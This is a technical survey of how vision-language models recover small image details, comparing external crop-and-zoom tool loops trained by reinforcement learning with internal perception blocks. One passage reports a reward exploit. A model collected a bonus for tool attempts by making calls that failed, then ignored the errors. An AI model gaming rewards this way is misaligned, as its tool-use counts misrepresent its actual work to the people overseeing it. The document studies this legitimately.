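# Looking Again at an Image: External Zoom Tools Compared with Internal Perception in Multimodal Models

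## How a model takes in an image, and two ways of looking again

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use these models to extract figures from invoices, interpret charts and operate computer screens. The models do worse on small details, such as a distant number plate in a car park or one tick mark on a crowded axis, than on whatever fills the frame. When a question depends on a small detail, a model can look for it in two ways. It can call an external tool, usually one that crops and enlarges part of the image, and continue once it has the result. Or it can extract the detail from the image data it already has, without interrupting its answer. Whether the second way can work depends on how the image was processed before it reached the language model.

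### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model operates on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words converted to lists of numbers, so an image has to be converted to the same form. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, does this in two steps. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, and computes a list of numbers for each, mixing in information from other patches. A small network, the merger, then compresses every two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. Each visual token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and the software resizes the image before encoding so that its height and width are multiples of 28.

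An image of height $H$ and width $W$ thus becomes $(H/28) \times (W/28)$ tokens. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, the figure given in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts from images. The successor model keeps the two-by-two merge but uses 16-pixel patches, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels and the same image becomes 784 tokens. The first Qwen-VL used a fixed input size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that the token count began to vary with image size in Qwen2-VL.

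More tokens require more memory and computing time, so developers set a pixel budget, the largest number of pixels the model accepts per image, and the software shrinks anything bigger. Qwen's model card for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL lists a default range of 4 to 16,384 visual tokens per image and a suggested range of 256 to 1,280 for users who want to balance speed and memory.

### A sign in a 4K photo

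Take a street photo of 3840 by 2160 pixels with a shop sign in it, 60 pixels wide and 30 high, and a question about what the sign says. Suppose the budget sits at the top of Qwen's suggested range: 1,280 tokens of 28 by 28 pixels, or 1,003,520 pixels. The photo has 8,294,400. To fit, both sides have to shrink by the factor

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1{,}003{,}520}{8{,}294{,}400}} \approx 0.35$$

which gives about 1336 by 751 pixels, or 1316 by 728 after rounding down to multiples of 28. That is 47 by 26 tokens, 1,222 in all. The sign now measures about 21 by 10 pixels. It fills roughly a quarter of one token's area and shares the rest with brickwork. If it carries eight letters, each letter has between two and three pixels of width left, and no amount of reasoning afterwards will bring back the strokes that the resizing averaged away.

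A crop can recover detail lost when the full image was shrunk. If the model outputs the coordinates of a 600 by 300 rectangle around the sign, outside software can cut that rectangle from the original file. The crop has 180,000 pixels, which is under the budget, so it isn't shrunk and the sign keeps its full size of 60 by 30 pixels, about two tokens wide and one high. If the software also doubles the crop's width and height, the sign covers the area of about nine tokens.

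All of this assumes the lower token budget. Qwen's default limit of 16,384 tokens allows 12.8 million pixels, so the whole photo goes in at essentially full size, using about 10,500 tokens. The encoder already receives the sign at 60 by 30 pixels, and cropping adds no information from the file. The same tool, used with the same model and photo, therefore supplies missing information only under the lower budget. Experiments on zoom tools are hard to interpret without knowing which budget was used.

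Commercial models differ just as much. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its Claude models, lists this photo size among its examples, and OpenAI publishes resizing rules that readers can use to work out the rest.

| Model and setting | Photo after resizing (pixels) | Sign after resizing (pixels) | Units covering the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 1,280-token limit | 1316 × 728 | 21 × 10 | 1,222 tokens |
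| Qwen2.5-VL, default limit | 3836 × 2156 | 60 × 30 | 10,549 tokens |
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 | 23 × 11 | 1,560 tokens |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 40 × 20 | 4,784 tokens |
| OpenAI o3 (2025), high detail | 1365 × 768 | 21 × 11 | 6 tiles of 512 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 2104 × 1184 | 33 × 16 | about 2,440 patches of 32 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3840 × 2160 | 60 × 30 | 8,160 patches of 32 pixels |

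Budgets have been growing. Anthropic said when it introduced Claude Opus 4.7 that the model's pixel limit was more than three times that of earlier Claude models. The newest models therefore lose much less detail from an ordinary photo than the 2025 models used in much of the zoom research. Very large images can still exceed the limits. An 8K image of 7680 by 4320 pixels needs 32,400 of OpenAI's patches, which is over the limit of 30,000, so the service rejects it at the default setting.

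### Detail that blurs without any shrinking

Shrinking an image is the crudest way to lose detail, but the encoder also appears to lose some. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) probed the encoder of Qwen3.8, a more recent Qwen model with 32-pixel tokens. They trained simple linear decoders to rebuild each image patch from its token, then measured the finest pattern for which a decoder could recover at least half of the variation. After the encoder's first stage, this limit was 16 cycles per token, the most that the sampling allows (a cycle is one light stripe plus one dark). After the whole encoder, it was 0.77 cycles per token, or about one cycle every 42 pixels. A linear decoder can't recover information stored nonlinearly, so 0.77 probably understates the detail in the tokens. But a second test also suggested that fine detail is lost. When the researchers swapped the light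 and dark stripes of a fine grating, the early features changed drastically (a cosine distance of 1.42, where 2 means opposite), while the final token hardly changed (0.07).

Their counting experiment is more interesting for internal perception. They placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A linear classifier reading the ten tokens got the count right every time. Given the same tokens, the language model scored 93% or better when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 27% when the numbers were equal, and zero when there were more shapes. The tokens still contained the evidence, but the language model failed to extract it. Researchers call such failures computation-bound, and call failures information-bound when the encoding loses the evidence.

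Enlarging an image can help in such cases even though it adds no information. A test photo in *ResVision* shows a shoe with four white stripes. At native size, the stripes fall across two tokens and the model counts three. When the whole photo is enlarged four times, they fall across eight tokens and the model counts four, in one pass and with no tool. On each of five fine-detail benchmarks, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with the same fourfold enlargement matched or beat VISTA, a crop-and-zoom method. This means that cropping partly serves to spread pixels the model already had over more tokens.

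Cropping also weakens the link between a detail and its place in the scene, because the encoder processes the crop as a separate picture with its own coordinates. Enlarging the whole image avoids this problem. When Zhan and colleagues asked a model to match an enlarged crop to its location in the full image, accuracy was 40 to 48% with the crop alone and 72% when the model also received a higher-resolution full image.

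### Reasoning, tool calls and reinforcement learning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers get models to do this through prompting, training on worked solutions, or reinforcement learning (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*). When the input includes an image, the model usually encodes it once and then reasons only in text. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, regard this single encoding as a bottleneck.

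A tool call is text in an agreed format. Some systems use a separate marker for each action, while others, Yao and colleagues explain, use one general marker that encloses the tool's name and inputs. For a crop, the inputs are four numbers that set the corners of a rectangle. When the program running the model detects the marker, it pauses generation, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's context and resumes generation.

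Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts: a rule scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The variant that recurs in work on zoom tools is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt with any tool calls included. Each rollout earns a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is the distance of that reward from the group's average, in standard deviations:

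$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one of four rollouts is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. Training raises the probability of the right rollout and lowers that of the others, with a cap on how much a single update can change them. The group average replaces the second trained network that the older method PPO needs. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

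### Two designs, and three questions that tell them apart

The external loop runs over several turns. The model receives the photo, shrunk if necessary, and writes some reasoning and then a tool call. Outside software performs the operation and returns an observation, which may be a crop, a box or some recognised text. If the observation is an image, the encoder turns it into new visual tokens. Each observation lengthens the context, and the model then either makes another call or answers. Crop-and-zoom is the most common such tool. Its drawback is that the model must use the first view to decide where to crop, and in that view the sign may be a smudge of 21 by 10 pixels.

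In internal perception, the model extracts visual evidence as it writes, within a single generation and without an outside tool or new pixels. Some designs reserve a marked part of the answer, called a perception block, only for reporting what is in the image. The encoder runs once, but the visual tokens stay in the context, and the model can use them again for every word it generates. After it has written text that narrows the search to "the sign left of the door", it can extract different information from the same tokens. However, it cannot recover letters that were lost when the image was resized.

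Published systems do not always fit the design that their descriptions suggest. Three questions sort them better:

- Who chooses the region? It may be the model itself, by writing coordinates, or a separate detector, or a search procedure that the developers fixed in advance.
- Who processes it? Cropping software only moves pixels, and the model still has to interpret them. A text-recognition engine does the interpreting itself and hands back words.
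- Do new pixels enter? That is, does the encoder receive image data that the first view lacked? (Plain enlargement is a borderline case, with more tokens and no more information.)

DeepEyes, a model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, is a good case for asking all three questions. It is an external loop in which the model writes coordinates, software crops the original image there, and the crops join the context for the same model to interpret. The crops add new pixels whenever the model's first view was a shrunken version of the image. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) define observation tokens as ones that "come from external function calls rather than the model itself". They also call the model's grounding ability, meaning its ability to give the coordinates of something in the image, an "intrinsic function", in contrast to external specialised models. That label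 can sound like internal perception. It is fair insofar as no second specialist network takes part, but it doesn't indicate where the pixels came from.

Su and colleagues use the word "intrinsic" in yet another sense. The "intrinsic" stage in their scheme covers models that generate a new picture as a step in their reasoning, such as a room with the furniture rearranged, whereas internal perception produces no picture.

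### How the zoom loop came about

Early systems kept the language model separate from the vision tools. VisProg, ViperGPT and MM-REACT, from 2022 and 2023, had a language model combine calls to ready-made vision modules. In VisProg and ViperGPT, the model did this by writing a short program. V*, from late 2023, looked for small objects with a guided visual search that goes through a large image region by region. Its search system, SEAL, followed a procedure set by its developers, as did several successors.

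OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, manipulated images during its chain of thought, with no such fixed procedure. OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained the model to do this, and open projects such as DeepEyes tried to reproduce the behaviour through reinforcement learning. Under OpenAI's published rules, o3 received a 4K photo at about 36% of its original width, so cropping could recover much of the detail lost in shrinking the image.

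### The benchmarks that recur

Most comparisons of the two designs use some of the same five tests.

| Benchmark | Questions | What they ask | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 191 | Attributes of a small object (115); relative position of two objects (76) | About 2246 × 1582 on average |
| HR-Bench 8K | 200 | Half on a single object, half on several objects together | 8K |
| HR-Bench 4K | 200 | The same questions | 4K, cut from the 8K images |
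| VisualProbe | About 500 | Small targets among many distractors, in easy, medium and hard sets | High resolution, varying |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 1,919 | Perception and reasoning on text in scenes, remote sensing, diagrams and tables, monitoring footage and driving | About 2000 × 1500 on average in the full set |

V* and HR-Bench are small. On V*, each question counts for half a percentage point, and a model that scores 90% has a standard error of about two points, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better. V* also leaves little room for improvement, since Zheng and colleagues report that o3 scored 95.7% on it.

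The image sizes matter at least as much. Under Qwen2.5-VL's default ceiling, V* and HR-Bench 4K images of typical size enter at full resolution, so a crop can only enlarge what is already there. An 8K image shrinks to about 62% of its width under that ceiling, and to 17% under the lower, 1,280-token budget. Crops should therefore help most on HR-Bench 8K, and one comparison in *DeepEyes* fits that. Zheng and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same data to reason in text only, without crops. The cropping version led this one by 1.6 points on V* (90.1 against 88.5%) and trailed it by 0.3 on HR-Bench 4K, but led by 11.8 on HR-Bench 8K (72.6 against 60.8%). Missing pixels cannot fully explain that last gap, because the text-only version also scored 4.5 points below the untrained base model on HR-Bench 8K, and neither used crops.

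## How the external crop-and-zoom loop works and is trained

To use an external loop well, a model has to learn when to call the crop tool and where to place the crop. The 2025 training recipes mostly addressed when to crop, because untrained models rarely zoomed. More recent work addresses where to crop, and misplaced crops now account for most of the errors that tool-using models make on V*.

### One rollout, message by message

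The walkthrough below follows Qwen3-VL's tool format, as documented in *Learning Where to Look* (2026). The coordinates are illustrative and refer to the street photo from the previous section, which is 3840 by 2160 pixels and contains a shop sign 60 pixels wide and 30 high. The sign's top-left corner is 2,410 pixels from the left edge and 1,010 from the top.

The rollout opens with a system message that describes the function `image_zoom_in_tool` and its three required inputs. `bbox_2d` holds four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a rectangle, `label` is a short name for its contents, and `img_idx` is the number of the image to crop. The message also includes instructions to make one call at a time and wait for the result. A user message then supplies the photo, the question, any answer options, and instructions to reason first, call the tool if needed and mark the final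 answer.

As before, the lower pixel budget reduces the sign to 21 by 10 pixels. The model writes that there seems to be a sign beside the door, too small to read, and then makes a call with these arguments:

`{"bbox_2d": [600, 450, 700, 550], "label": "shop sign", "img_idx": 0}`

Coordinates run from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the image. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the program converts them with

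$$x_{\text{px}} = \frac{x}{1000}\,W, \qquad y_{\text{px}} = \frac{y}{1000}\,H$$

The left edge becomes 0.6 × 3840 = 2304, the right edge 2688, the top 972 and the bottom 1188. The crop measures 384 by 216 pixels and contains the sign. Relative coordinates are convenient because the same four numbers apply to both the shrunken copy given to the model and the full-size file.

The program keeps a numbered list of images. The photo is number 0, and the crop joins the list as number 1 and enters the context in a tool message. The model can now crop the crop:

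`{"bbox_2d": [250, 125, 500, 375], "label": "lettering on sign", "img_idx": 1}`

These coordinates refer to the 384 by 216 crop, so the program cuts out a piece of 96 by 54 pixels, from 96 to 192 across and from 27 to 81 down. With the same box and `img_idx` 0, the model would have received a 960 by 540 section of the street that doesn't include the sign.

The second crop adds no new pixels, but it can still help if the software enlarges small images. Suppose the software scales every image up to at least 256 tokens, the minimum Qwen suggests for Qwen2.5-VL. With Qwen3-VL's 32-pixel tokens, the sign then covers about 6 tokens in the first crop and about 90 in the second. The model reads the lettering and writes its answer between the agreed markers, and the program stops. The program also stops after an invalid call or at a turn limit. *Learning Where to Look* sets this limit at five model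 turns in training and ten tool-use turns in testing.

A crop restores lost detail only if the program keeps the original file as image number 0, rather than a copy already shrunk to the pixel budget. *Learning Where to Look* resizes HR-Bench images to the model's visual grid before inference, so its crops may add less detail than the "8K" in the benchmark's name suggests.

Other systems use the same loop with different details. *Neos* (2026), which combines image inspection with web search, labels the question's image as image 1 and allows 50 turns. On the last turn, the program disables the tools and instructs the model to answer from what it has collected. In *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026), a model with frozen weights searches in three turns and can take several crops in one of them, such as five candidate Waldos at once.

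A rollout in *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model may need to crop more than once. The model received a tall infographic about Marvel films and had to say in which film Tony Stark builds armour to save his life. Its first box, [225, 100, 675, 300] in pixels, covered the title. The model wrote that the relevant section was not visible, tried [1012, 300, 1387, 600] on the original image, and found the panel for *Iron Man*.

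### Why a description of the tool is not enough

Su, Wang and colleagues also described the visual operations to the standard Qwen2.5-VL-7B without training it to use them. The model used them in 20.2% of rollouts on the training questions. Of those rollouts, 40.6% hit an execution error, 36.2% ended in a wrong answer and 23.2% were correct. Rollouts that reasoned only in text were correct 49.5% of the time.

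Reinforcement learning makes this worse. Under GRPO, if zooming fails more often than answering directly, the zooming rollouts get negative advantages, so the model zooms less and gets less practice at it. Many training questions don't need a crop, so the model can raise its reward without learning to use one. *Pixel Reasoner* calls this a "learning trap" and reports that tool use fell from about 20% to zero when the standard model was trained this way.

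Four systems from 2025 and 2026, all starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, escape the trap in different ways. They are DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) and Thyme (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

| System | Worked examples before reinforcement learning | Reward or rule beyond correctness and format | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | None | Bonus when a correct answer used a crop | Crop |
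| Pixel Reasoner | 7,500 | Bonus for trying an operation while few rollouts do; penalty for more than one | Crop; select video frames |
| Mini-o3 | About 6,000 | No tool bonus; training ignores unfinished rollouts | Crop, including crops of crops |
| Thyme | About 500,000 | Bonus when the reasoning supports a correct answer | Any image operation or calculation, written as code |

All four exclude the observations from the training loss because the crop's tokens are part of the rollout but the model didn't generate them. When Zhang and colleagues tried supervised training without this exclusion, their model tended to write the tool's output itself instead of waiting for it.

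### DeepEyes: paying for crops that end well

Zheng and colleagues skipped the worked examples and relied on the choice of questions and on the reward. For a rollout $\tau$, the reward is

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) + R_{\text{format}}(\tau) + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) > 0]\; R_{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

The three terms score the answer, the format and the use of the tool. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a rollout gets the bonus for cropping only if its final answer is correct.

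*Learning Where to Look*, in its version of this reward, gives 0.8 for a correct answer, adds 1.2 if the correct rollout also used the zoom tool, and deducts 0.2 for bad format. A correct answer therefore earns 0.8 without a crop and 2.0 with one. If all four rollouts in a group are correct but only one zoomed, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as if they had been wrong. The reward thus trains the model to zoom even on questions it can already answer without zooming, so frequent zooming after such training is poor evidence that the model needs to zoom.

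Zheng and colleagues compared three bonus settings. Without a bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. With a bonus for every crop, whether or not the answer was right, it kept cropping at a low, flat rate. With the conditional bonus, cropping gradually increased and scores were the best of the three. On HR-Bench 4K, the conditional bonus scored 75.1%, the unconditional bonus 72.1%, and no bonus only 53.4%. The last figure is hard to interpret because the same team's text-only model, which never cropped, scored 75.4%, so something besides the loss of cropping must have gone wrong in the no-bonus run.

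Data selection largely took the place of the worked examples used elsewhere. The mix has about 47,000 questions, of which 47% concern small details in photos, 30% scientific charts and 23% general reasoning. The team removed questions that the base model always or never got right, because these would mostly have produced groups of answers with equal rewards, leaving nothing to learn from. They kept only the photo questions that the model could answer when given the correct region. Training on unfiltered photo questions left the HR-Bench 4K score at 68.9%, close to the base model's, while training on filtered ones raised it to 74.1%. Training on photo questions alone also lowered the MathVerse score from 45.6% to 41.3%, and using the full mix reversed that drop.

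Over 80 training steps, the model's use of cropping went through three phases. Up to step 20, it cropped more and more but often in the wrong place. From then until about step 45, it cropped heavily and its crop boxes improved. After that, it cropped less while accuracy held steady. Zheng and colleagues interpret this last phase as the model narrowing the search internally before confirming a guess with a crop.

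### Pixel Reasoner: paying for attempts

Su, Wang and colleagues began with supervised training on 7,500 worked examples, 2,000 of them text only. When they let GPT-4o write whole solutions, it sometimes cropped the wrong region and reached the right answer anyway, which would have taught the model to ignore its crops. So they built the examples from a template in which the model describes the whole image, crops the region known to hold the answer, describes the crop, and answers. In 70% of the image examples, they first inserted one or two bad crops, either off target or far too large, to teach the model to recover, and excluded the calls that made them from the training loss.

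Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that pays for trying:

$$r' = r + \alpha\,\max(H - \rho,\, 0)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{operation used}] + \beta\,\min(N - n,\, 0)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\rho$ is the share of the question's rollouts that use a visual operation, and $n$ is the number of operations in the rollout being scored. The team set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$, $H = 0.3$ and $N = 1$, with eight rollouts per question. If only one of the eight rollouts crops the image, $\rho$ is 0.125 and that rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.0875, even if its answer is wrong. If two crop, each gets 0.025. If three or more crop, $\rho$ exceeds 0.3 and none gets a bonus. Each operation after the first subtracts 0.05 from the rollout's reward.

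DeepEyes rewards a crop in any correct rollout throughout training, whereas this bonus is small and turns off automatically, but it still changed how often the model used the tool. In runs that started from the same supervised model, tool use fell from about 55% of rollouts to zero within 240 steps without the bonus. With the bonus, it dipped, stayed flat for about 150 steps and then climbed to about 80%. The effect on accuracy was smaller. The bonus raised accuracy on V* by 3.2 points, from 81.1% to 84.3%. That is a difference of about six questions, though accuracy was also higher with the bonus on the other three benchmarks.

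A model can also exploit a bonus for attempting tool calls. When the team left the recovery examples out of the supervised stage, the trained model made calls that failed, received the bonus, ignored the error messages and answered from text reasoning. A count of its tool calls would have overstated how much it relied on the tool.

### Mini-o3: many turns

Lai and colleagues noticed that DeepEyes used its tool about once per question on HR-Bench 4K, so they built Mini-o3 to keep searching. Each tool call can crop the original image or any earlier observation. The team wrote six demonstrations of behaviour such as backtracking after a wrong guess, and had an existing vision-language model imitate them on new questions. They kept the roughly 6,000 rollouts that ended in a correct answer and trained Mini-o3 on them before reinforcement learning. Without this initial training, reinforcement learning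 produced a model that averaged 1.0 turns and scored 25.4% on the hard part of VisualProbe, compared with 44.4% with it.

Long searches run into a practical limit. Training allowed only six turns, and early on more than 20% of rollouts hit a limit before answering. Ordinary GRPO gives those rollouts zero reward, hence usually a negative advantage, and the model learns to answer early. Lai and colleagues multiply each advantage by a mask:

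$$A'_i = M_i A_i, \qquad M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ stays within the turn and context limits} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then average over the finished rollouts only, so an unfinished search counts neither for nor against the model. In tests with a 32-turn limit, 14% of the masked model's correct rollouts on the hard questions took eight or more turns, compared with 1% for a model trained without the mask.

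The pixel budget shaped the model's behaviour as much as the reward did. The model's context holds 32,000 tokens, and at the default budget of about 12 million pixels per image, two full-size images nearly fill it. Lai and colleagues lowered the budget to 2 million pixels per image to make room for more turns.

| Pixel budget | Average turns | VisualProbe hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 8.0 | 36.4 |
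| 1 million | 6.3 | 44.4 |
| 2 million | 6.5 | 48.0 |
| 12 million | 1.0 | 36.1 |

At 12 million pixels, the context leaves little room for a second look, so the last row combines better vision with almost no search. It therefore does not show that a sharper first view hurts. But the lower pixel budget also creates part of the need for the tool.

### Thyme: writing code instead of coordinates

A model that can only specify a crop box can't straighten a tilted page. In *Thyme*, the model writes a short Python program that can crop, enlarge or rotate the image, raise its contrast, do arithmetic, or combine several of these operations. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks file deletion and stops execution after ten seconds. Because a 7-billion-parameter model often makes small mistakes, the sandbox also fixes indentation, adds missing imports and trims crop boxes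 that extend past the image's edge.

Zhang and colleagues taught this with about 500,000 supervised examples, far more than the others used. Of these, 100,000 answer directly without code, to show the model when not to use the tool. The model imitated the examples with two rounds of code by writing a poor program first and correcting it in the next round. To fix this, they trained only on the last round.

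In reinforcement learning, code is more fragile than prose, since one stray character in a variable name can break a program. Zhang and colleagues therefore switch the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, from 1 for reasoning to 0 for code. Without the switch, most of the code in training rollouts failed and the model drifted towards writing none, which is the learning trap again. Their reward is

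$$r = R_{\text{result}} \times (1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where the consistency term scores whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Because it multiplies the result, a wrong answer gains nothing from being consistent. The formula has no term for tool use. A direct answer and one reached through code earn the same if both are right and consistent, so this reward, unlike the DeepEyes bonus, doesn't favour tool calls for their own sake.

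### Observation Policy Optimization: scoring the crop itself

All four recipes give one score to the whole rollout. Training therefore discourages cropping the right sign if the model then misreads it, and encourages cropping an irrelevant tree if the model then guesses the correct answer.

*Learning Where to Look* presents evidence that this matters. Qwen3-VL-8B with the zoom tool got 23 of the 191 V* questions wrong, and in about 17 of those cases it had failed to crop the evidence. After DeepEyes-style training it got 19 wrong, about 15 of them for the same reason. Larger models also fail this way. Hand inspection of 50 failures across Qwen3-VL-32B, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Max attributed 41 to not finding the evidence. The model's token probabilities also suggest that choosing where to crop is the weak point. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, averaged 0.52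 on box coordinates, 0.23 on reasoning and 0.006 on answers.

The method, Observation Policy Optimization, leaves the loop as it is and changes how training samples and scores it:

1. For each question, the program starts two rollouts and pauses each at its first zoom call. It has six more rollouts to spend.
2. It measures the entropy of the box coordinates, relative to the text just before them, and spends more of the six where the model was unusually undecided.
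3. Each new rollout keeps everything up to the call and generates the rest afresh, usually with a different box. The program discards boxes that overlap too much with earlier ones.
4. A separate model, Qwen3-VL-Max, sees the question, the correct answer and each crop, and rates the crop as insufficient (−1), partial (0) or sufficient (+1) evidence for that answer.
5. The program compares these ratings only among rollouts that share the same beginning, using the GRPO formula, which gives each crop a local advantage.

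The advantage for token $t$ of rollout $i$ is then

$$A_{i,t} = (1 - m_{i,t})\,A_i^{\text{global}} + m_{i,t}\,\lambda\,A_i^{\text{local}}$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for the tokens of the box, label and image index and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the local signal. Suppose three rollouts branch from the same reasoning, and only the first crop shows the sign. The ratings 1, −1, −1 give local advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. If the first rollout goes on to misread the sign, training discourages its reasoning and answer but still encourages its box.

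On Qwen3-VL-8B, this approach beat DeepEyes-style training with the same base model, data and tool by 2.6 points on V*, 3.1 on HR-Bench 4K and 3.0 on HR-Bench 8K. For the 2-billion-parameter version, the margins were 3.2, 6.9 and 5.3 points. On the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the margin on HR-Bench 8K was only 0.1 points. None of these figures have error bars.

Applying the judge's rating to the crop tokens alone does seem to help. In an ablation on the 2B model, scores fell by 2.1, 1.9 and 2.6 points on the three benchmarks when the rating counted towards the whole rollout instead. However, the judge is a stronger model that knows the correct answer, so this extra information may also contribute to the improvement.

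### Detectors, text recognisers and depth tools

Specialist tools do some of the interpretation that cropping software leaves to the model. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. A text recogniser returns strings, usually with their positions. A depth estimator returns a number for every pixel indicating how near the surface is. Adding such a tool barely changes the protocol, since the developer describes another function in the prompt and the model calls it by name. Zheng and colleagues added a rotation tool to DeepEyes in this way without retraining, and accuracy on randomly rotated text images rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

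According to *InSight-doc* (2026), the early visual search systems relied on external detectors or scripts and typically searched in a single round. *InSight-o3* (2025) brings back a more flexible division of labour, with one agent that reasons and another that searches the image for the regions needed.

A specialist tool's mistakes are harder to catch than a bad crop. The model can see when it has cropped the wrong door and try again. But a text recogniser that misreads "88" as "B8" gives no sign of the error, so the model has to compare the string with its own view of the image, which may be the same blurred view that led it to call the tool.

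Dense outputs such as depth maps can also be hard for the model to read. A depth map is usually returned as a picture in which brightness or colour stands for distance, and the model has to interpret it like any other image. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), Janjua, Silva and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 Mini does this. They gave it a depth map and several solved examples, then asked it to order patches of the image from near to far. They scored the order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. As the grid of patches became finer, τ quickly approached zero, even though the map contained the correct order.

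Their remedy, Perception Programs, needs no training. Ordinary code rewrites the tool's output as a short structured text before passing it to the model. Each entry has an identifier, a position on a 0 to 1000 scale, a reading and sometimes a label. For depth, the code divides the map into a grid, lists the smallest and largest value in each cell, and adds statements such as "cell 7 is in front of cell 8" when the average depths of two neighbouring cells differ by more than a set margin. For optical flow, which tracks how points shift between two images, the code labels each cell "left" or "right". It passes detections on as text, almost unchanged.

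The researchers ran six tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, with the images alone, with the raw tool output added, and with the rewritten output, called Perception Programs, added. With Perception Programs, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 41.35% to 86.47% on multi-view reasoning and from 52.42% to 81.45% on relative depth. Compared with raw tool output, the average gain was 19.48 points for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.18 points for three small open models. When the researchers asked the model to put the visual cues into words itself, its descriptions were noisy and its performance dropped.

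The gains are large and make a good case that format can matter more than access to a tool. But sometimes the program also did much of the visual comparison, beyond translating the tool's output into text. In the jigsaw task, the raw-tool condition showed the model two pictures, each completed with one candidate piece, while the program listed numerical similarity scores for the edges of each piece. In the semantic correspondence task, the program gave a similarity score for each of the four answer options, so the model had little to do beyond picking the highest. The depth results are better evidence about format, because the text summarises the same map that the model failed to read as a picture.

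The researchers also chose the right tool for every task in advance, so the study doesn't test whether a model would select it on its own. The results don't carry over directly to zooming either, because a crop is an ordinary picture that the model can already process without such translation.

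## How a model can use its own perception as an internal function

Tools such as croppers and depth estimators supply better evidence, but the model still has to read it. MoCA (Modality-Aware Credit Assignment) is a training method that targets only this reading and uses no image tools. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the model that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner also started from. They describe the trained model as treating its own perception "as an internal function". The phrase is an analogy with a tool call, because the model opens a perception block and continues writing without pausing or running another program.

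### Alternating blocks

A standing instruction in the prompt requires the model to alternate between reasoning blocks, where it plans, infers and checks, and perception blocks, where it must quote the exact text or list the exact details it relies on.

In one example, the model is given a scanned report and asked for the cost limit on a one-year renewal of a property management agreement. It first reasons about where in the document the figure might be, then writes a perception block quoting the passage that approves the renewal. The passage gives a limit, but the model reasons that another section might mention it too. It writes a second perception block reporting no other mention, then answers $374,355. Each reasoning block determines what the model looks for next, much as reasoning determines the next crop in an external loop.

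The separation also lets training score the two kinds of block differently. A single score for the whole rollout penalises a correct chart reading if the model then subtracts incorrectly, just as it penalises a good crop that the model then misreads. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, found signs of this problem when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary GRPO and sorted its mistakes on WeMath, a set of visual maths problems. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but perception errors fell by only 7.6%. With their method, PRCO, which rewards perception separately, perception errors fell by 39.2%.

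### The blindfolded test

Perception blocks are hard to score because descriptions have no answer key, so Wang and colleagues score them by their usefulness. After each rollout, the training program gives the perception blocks and the question to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a text-only language model, without the image or the reasoning blocks. If Qwen answers correctly, the perception reward $R_P$ is 1; otherwise it is 0. If the question asks what a shop sign says, "the sign left of the door reads BAKERY" would pass and "there is a sign left of the door" would fail. A penalty on perception text longer than about 800 tokens discourages the model being trained from transcribing the whole image.

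The test measures whether the description is sufficient, which is a weaker requirement than being true. A description with three false details still passes if the detail that matters is correct.

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had already used a version of this test in which the model being trained answers again from its own description, without the image. This version needs no second model, but a wrong answer can mean either a poor description or poor reasoning. Wang and colleagues use a larger, separate model as the reader so that a wrong answer more often means the description was poor.

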